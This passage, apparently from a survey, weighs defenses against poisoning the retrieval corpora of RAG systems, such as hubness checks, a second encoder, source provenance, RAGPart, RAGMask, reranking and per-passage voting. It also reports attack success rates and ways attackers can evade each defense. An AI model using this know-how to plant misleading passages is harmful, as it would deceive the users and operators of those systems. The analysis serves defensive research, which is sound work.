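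A better attack could probably exceed 9.6%. Once a filter limits embedding length, attacking a dot-product retriever is much like attacking one that uses cosine similarity, and GASLITE's average top-10 rate on the five cosine retrievers ranged from 27% to 79%. The comparison is loose because the encoders differ, but Ben-Tov and Sharif also expect that an attacker could find a better balance between embedding length and success.

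The filter is useless on cosine retrievers, which ignore embedding length. It may also do little on a dot-product model such as ANCE, because the last layer rescales every embedding, which should keep their lengths similar. GASLITE still reached the top ten on ANCE for 61% of topic queries. An unoptimized false statement in plain prose should have an embedding of ordinary length on any retriever.

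### Closeness to many queries

A passage designed to be retrieved for many queries must be close to many of them in the embedding space. Researchers use the term hubness when a few vectors are similar to an unusually large number of others. An operator who keeps a log of past queries can test a new passage for hubness by counting how many of those queries would return it in their top ten results.

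MS MARCO has about half a million queries and 8.8 million passages. Each query returns ten passages, so the average passage appears in the results of 0.57 queries. The table gives the same count for planted passages, estimated from GASLITE's success rates. The estimate in the topic row is based on the assumption that E5's average rate over eight topics also holds for the 123 queries that mention Potter.

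| Target | Retriever | Planted passages | Target queries reached | Queries per planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any query | E5 | 100 | 9.5% | 475 |
| Any query | MiniLM | 100 | 0.9% | 47 |
| Harry Potter | E5 | 10 | 70% | 9 |
| One known query | either | 1 | 100% | 1 |

(These are minimum averages, because several planted passages may appear for the same query.)

A passage that appears for 475 queries stands out unless many genuine passages in the collection do the same, which the operator can check. Appearing for nine queries is a much weaker signal. A good page about Harry Potter will also appear for many of the 123 queries, so the planted passages look like popular ones. An attack on a single query doesn't produce this signal.

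The test requires little computation. Comparing a new 768-number embedding with half a million stored queries takes about 0.8 billion arithmetic operations, while encoding a 100-token passage with a BERT-sized model takes around 20 billion.

Attackers can respond by planting more passages that each cover fewer queries. Reaching 86 Potter queries takes ten passages at nine queries each, but 29 if the operator rejects any passage that appears for more than three queries. A limit on hubness therefore forces broad attacks to use more passages, which makes them easier to find by other means.

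Some encoders are easier to attack than others. E5's embeddings crowd into one part of the space, so even random pairs of texts have fairly high similarity, while MiniLM's are spread more evenly. With a single passage per topic, GASLITE's top-10 rate was 43% on E5 and 12% on MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that crowding helps the attacker because one passage can be near more queries, and they suggest training encoders to spread their embeddings out. However, they compared only a handful of models, which differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues also mention encoders trained to avoid hubs as a possible defense, but did not build one.

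### A second encoder

Passages optimized against one encoder usually rank poorly on others, even when the text is fluent. Zhang and colleagues used Contriever to make passages for trigger words, then tested them with the same queries on two other encoders, Sentence-T5 and MiniLM. The table gives top-10 rates, with top-100 rates in brackets.

| Method | Contriever | Sentence-T5 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
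| HotFlip | 68.6% (85.7%) | 2.5% (9.8%) | 2.9% (11.2%) |
| Low perplexity only | 73.4% (89.8%) | 5.3% (14.3%) | 1.1% (6.1%) |
| Readability score added | 64.5% (87.9%) | 1.9% (10.9%) | 2.4% (9.6%) |

An operator could search with two encoders and keep a passage only if both rank it well. If the system took Contriever's top ten and dropped any passage outside MiniLM's top 100, the readable adversarial passages would get through for at most 9.6% of queries, down from 64.5%.

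The rule also discards genuine passages on which the encoders disagree. Zhang and colleagues only suggest that poor transfer might serve as a defense, and they don't measure this loss. An operator could estimate it by applying the rule to queries with known answers and counting how often the right passage is removed. A looser limit, such as the top 1,000, would discard fewer genuine passages but let more planted ones through.

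The second encoder needs its own set of vectors. For MS MARCO, MiniLM's 384-number embeddings would take about 13.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Each query also requires a second encoding and a second search, which is far less work than generating an answer.

Zhang and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade the defense, and they propose research into attacks that optimize passages against several encoders at once. Keeping the second encoder secret would make such attacks harder, although an attacker could guess it from the short list of popular models.

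Some fluent adversarial documents already work against several retrievers. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite an irrelevant document so that a retriever returns it for a chosen query. The training rewards similarity to the query and to the original document, and penalizes copying the query's wording. They trained it using Contriever and report that the rewritten documents also had high success rates on other retrievers. This fits the idea that two encoders disagree mainly about text that exploits the quirks of one of them. If a passage ranks highly because it discusses what the user asked about, a second encoder that works properly will rank it highly too.

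### The source of a passage

None of the checks so far use information about who wrote the passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a product promotion, which shows why such information could help. They invented a phone called iGASLITE, which no passage in MS MARCO mentioned, and wrote an advertisement for it. They also added 200 passages promoting real brands. Ten copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for questions from people shopping for a phone. With optimized suffixes, the ten passages reached the top ten for 76.2% of test questions. Passages that mentioned the iPhone did so about as often, but the collection had some 115,000 of them.

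The retriever gives the two brands similar scores, but they would differ in how many independent sources mention them. Thousands of unrelated sites mention the iPhone, while all the text about iGASLITE would come from one attacker. An operator who records where each passage came from could limit how many results one account or website supplies, or require a second source before the system repeats a claim.

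Editing history can also help. On a wiki, an operator could index only page versions that have stood for a week, which gives other editors time to undo false changes. If 1% of legitimate passages and most planted ones come from new accounts, reviewing only passages from new accounts would cut false alarms about a hundredfold.

Rules that require independent sources or delay new documents also burden honest newcomers. A real phone from a new company has few independent sources at first, and a week's delay keeps out correct news as well as false reports. Attackers can respond by using old accounts, buying established websites or spreading their passages over several sites. This takes time and money, while improving the wording takes only computation. But the rules will not stop an attacker who already has a trusted account, and they work only if the operator knows a document's true source.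 That information is often missing from text that has passed through several copies or data suppliers.

### Splitting a passage

A passage with an optimized suffix is often retrieved almost entirely because of that suffix, while the rest of its text is about something else. Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defenses that check for this imbalance when a user searches.

RAGPart divides each document into fragments, say five, and embeds them separately. It then averages the embeddings in each group of three, which gives ten versions of the document. The system searches each version of the collection and returns the documents that appear most often in the ten result lists.

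The method relies on the fragments of an ordinary document having embeddings close to that of the whole document. Contriever's training encourages this directly by treating a random excerpt and its document as a matching pair. Pathmanathan and colleagues found the same tendency in other retrievers.

The similarities below are invented to show how the averages work. For dot-product scores, the similarity of the fragments' average embedding equals the average of their similarities.

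| Document | Whole document | Five fragments | Highest group of three | Lowest group of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and relevant | 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant, with a suffix | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| False and relevant | 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The document with the suffix outranks the genuine one as a whole but ranks below it in all ten groups. The false document does as well as the genuine one because it is relevant throughout.

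Pathmanathan and colleagues also work out how much of a document an attacker can optimize before the vote fails. They assume that one poisoned fragment in a group does no harm but two do. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten groups contain both. If three are poisoned, seven groups contain at least two, which is a majority. The attacker therefore has to make three fragments look relevant instead of one. An attacker who generates the whole text for the query would normally do that anyway.

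### Masking a passage

RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, perhaps 20 when it needs ten. In each document, it hides a few tokens at a time and measures how much the similarity to the query falls. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, it removes those tokens. It then ranks the documents again using the remaining text.

A document that ranks only because of a few optimized tokens drops out of the search results once RAGMask deletes those tokens. However, a genuine document can also depend on a few words. A page about Mount Everest's location may become much less similar to the question when "Everest" is hidden, so RAGMask could delete the name.

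The tests used Natural Questions and FiQA with four retrievers. For each of 512 queries, Pathmanathan and colleagues picked three irrelevant documents and altered them so the retriever would return them. The attacks included HotFlip, copied queries and the trained rewriter. Under GPT-2, rewritten documents for Natural Questions had a perplexity of 74, compared with 143 for unaltered ones, so a filter for high perplexity would miss them. Both defenses lowered the success of every attack, but the rewriter was harder to stop than the others.

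In a smaller test with the Multilingual E5 retriever, HotFlip's success rate rose from 16% to 90% as the optimizer ran longer, but it never exceeded 2% with RAGPart or 6% with RAGMask.

The defenses also make ordinary searches worse. The table shows how often Contriever retrieved at least one relevant document when nobody was attacking.

| Defense | Natural Questions | FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 58% |
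| RAGPart, single fragments | 55% | 31% |
| RAGPart, groups of three | 54% | 36% |
| RAGMask | 69% | 41% |

With groups of three, RAGPart causes a net loss of 24 successful searches in every 100 on Natural Questions, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe it as preserving the retriever's usefulness. That loss rate would apply across all searches, while attacks affect only a tiny share of them.

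RAGPart needs ten searches per query instead of one when it uses five fragments in groups of three, though the operator can compute the embeddings in advance. RAGMask has to run the encoder while the user waits. For 20 documents of 100 tokens each, hiding ten tokens at a time takes 200 encoder runs, and hiding one at a time takes 2,000.

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker could defeat RAGPart's averaging only with unusually long embedding vectors, which a filter on vector length would catch. They don't test such an attack, and a simpler one is to make every fragment of the document relevant to the query. They accept that neither defense can stop a document that says "The capital of France is Berlin" when a user asks for the capital. Such a document is on the subject, which is what a retriever measures.

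### Chunking and reranking

For reasons unrelated to security, many systems already split documents into chunks before encoding them, then score the candidate chunks a second time with a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each chunk together. A planted document has to get past both the splitting and the reranking.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks with and without these steps. The table gives the share of Natural Questions queries for which GPT-4o produced the attacker's answer. RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG are two recent attacks. Nie and colleagues designed their own attack, CRCP, to survive chunking and reranking.

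| Attack | Retrieval only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Nie and colleagues attribute the failures to chunks that contain only part of the attack. When they split PoisonedRAG documents into chunks of 128 characters, the median similarity of a document's best chunk was 0.32 times that of the whole document.

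This is hard to reconcile with how black-box PoisonedRAG works. Its documents begin with a copy of the question, which often fits within 128 characters, so the first chunk should be at least as similar to the query as the whole document. A reranker that prefers chunks with a direct answer should also favor a short passage written to state one. In the Harry Potter test described earlier, GASLITE's passages often still worked after being cut up and joined to other text.

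The paper is also inconsistent about CRCP's success rate. It reports a rate of at least 91.5% for reranker weights between 1 and 3, but its results at a weight of 1 are 71.2% and 72.0%. The collapse of the older attacks therefore needs to be replicated independently before an operator relies on it.

CRCP's way of adapting is plausible whatever the exact figures are. A language model writes a passage that answers the question falsely, then an optimizer adjusts it so that each chunk is relevant on its own, even if the chunk boundaries move. The optimizer also uses the score of a reranker like the one under attack. Attack success with GPT-4o fell to 55.8% without that score, and to 14.2% when the optimizer used only the retriever's score. Since every chunk of a CRCP document is meant to be relevant, the document would probably get past RAGPart as well, though Nie and colleagues did not test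 this.

Chunking adds no computation to a query beyond searching a larger index. Reranking runs the reranker once per candidate, so 100 candidates take 100 runs. Many operators already rerank to improve their results, and for them any protection it provides requires no extra computation.

### Answering from each passage separately

Even after a false passage on the right subject reaches the language model, the system can limit its effect on the answer. RobustRAG, a defense that Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. One planted passage, however persuasive, can therefore corrupt only one of those separate answers.

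Zhang and colleagues note that this works only if planted passages are in the minority. Pathmanathan and colleagues add that the retriever must find enough genuine passages and that each one must be able to answer the question by itself.

Attacks on a single question can break the first condition. When Sui and colleagues planted five passages per question, these filled 80.4% of the top-five places on their MS MARCO questions. With about four of the five passages planted, a system that takes the most common answer would choose the attacker's. Retrieving 15 passages would admit all five planted passages and ten others. But most of the Natural Questions queries that Cheng and colleagues used had no more than five relevant texts, so the best result for such a query is a tie. Voting is much more useful against an attacker who covers a whole topic with ten passages, because only one or two of them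 may appear in the results for any one question.

Questions that need facts from several documents, like those in HotpotQA, don't meet the second condition. No single passage contains the full answer, so the separate answers may all be wrong even without an attack. But reading each passage separately helps against a false claim that an attacker has spread over several passages. In the earlier example about *The Magic Flute*, only the passage that mentions "the Prague premiere" would support the answer "Prague".

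With five retrieved passages, the model has to produce five answers instead of one, and those answers then have to be combined. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this too much computation for most real systems.

Other defenses give the model all the passages but try to resolve conflicts between them. TrustRAG groups passages by their embeddings to find suspicious clusters, and AstuteRAG compares the retrieved text with what the model learned in training. TrustRAG's clustering presumably depends on planted passages resembling one another, which an attacker can avoid by varying them. AstuteRAG's comparison helps least with private or recent information, which is a main reason for using retrieval.

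Nie and colleagues tested these two and two similar defenses against CRCP. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 73.1% with AstuteRAG and to 69.0% with TrustRAG. Across four answering models and three datasets, it stayed between 65% and 86% with every defense. CRCP was not designed to evade these defenses, so an attacker who knew which defense was in use might do better.

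### Tracing an answer to its passages

A system can also check which passage determined the answer. The most direct method is to remove one passage at a time, generate the answer again and see whether it changes. With five passages, this means generating six answers, including the original. Another method is to use the answering model's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each token as it writes. This takes less computation because the model already calculates the weights, but it measures influence less directly.

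Both methods assume that a planted passage influences the answer more than the others do. This holds when one false passage overrides four genuine ones, but not when the attacker plants four that agree, because removing any one leaves three and the answer stays the same. The system could remove passages in groups, but five passages have 31 non-empty groups, and it would have to generate a new answer for each.

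A legitimate passage can also have great influence on an answer. When only one page in the collection lists the dimensions of a machine part, removing that page changes the answer every time. Influence is therefore better suited to choosing which passages to check than to rejecting them. If one passage determined the answer, the system can show it to the user with its source, or look for a second source before it replies.
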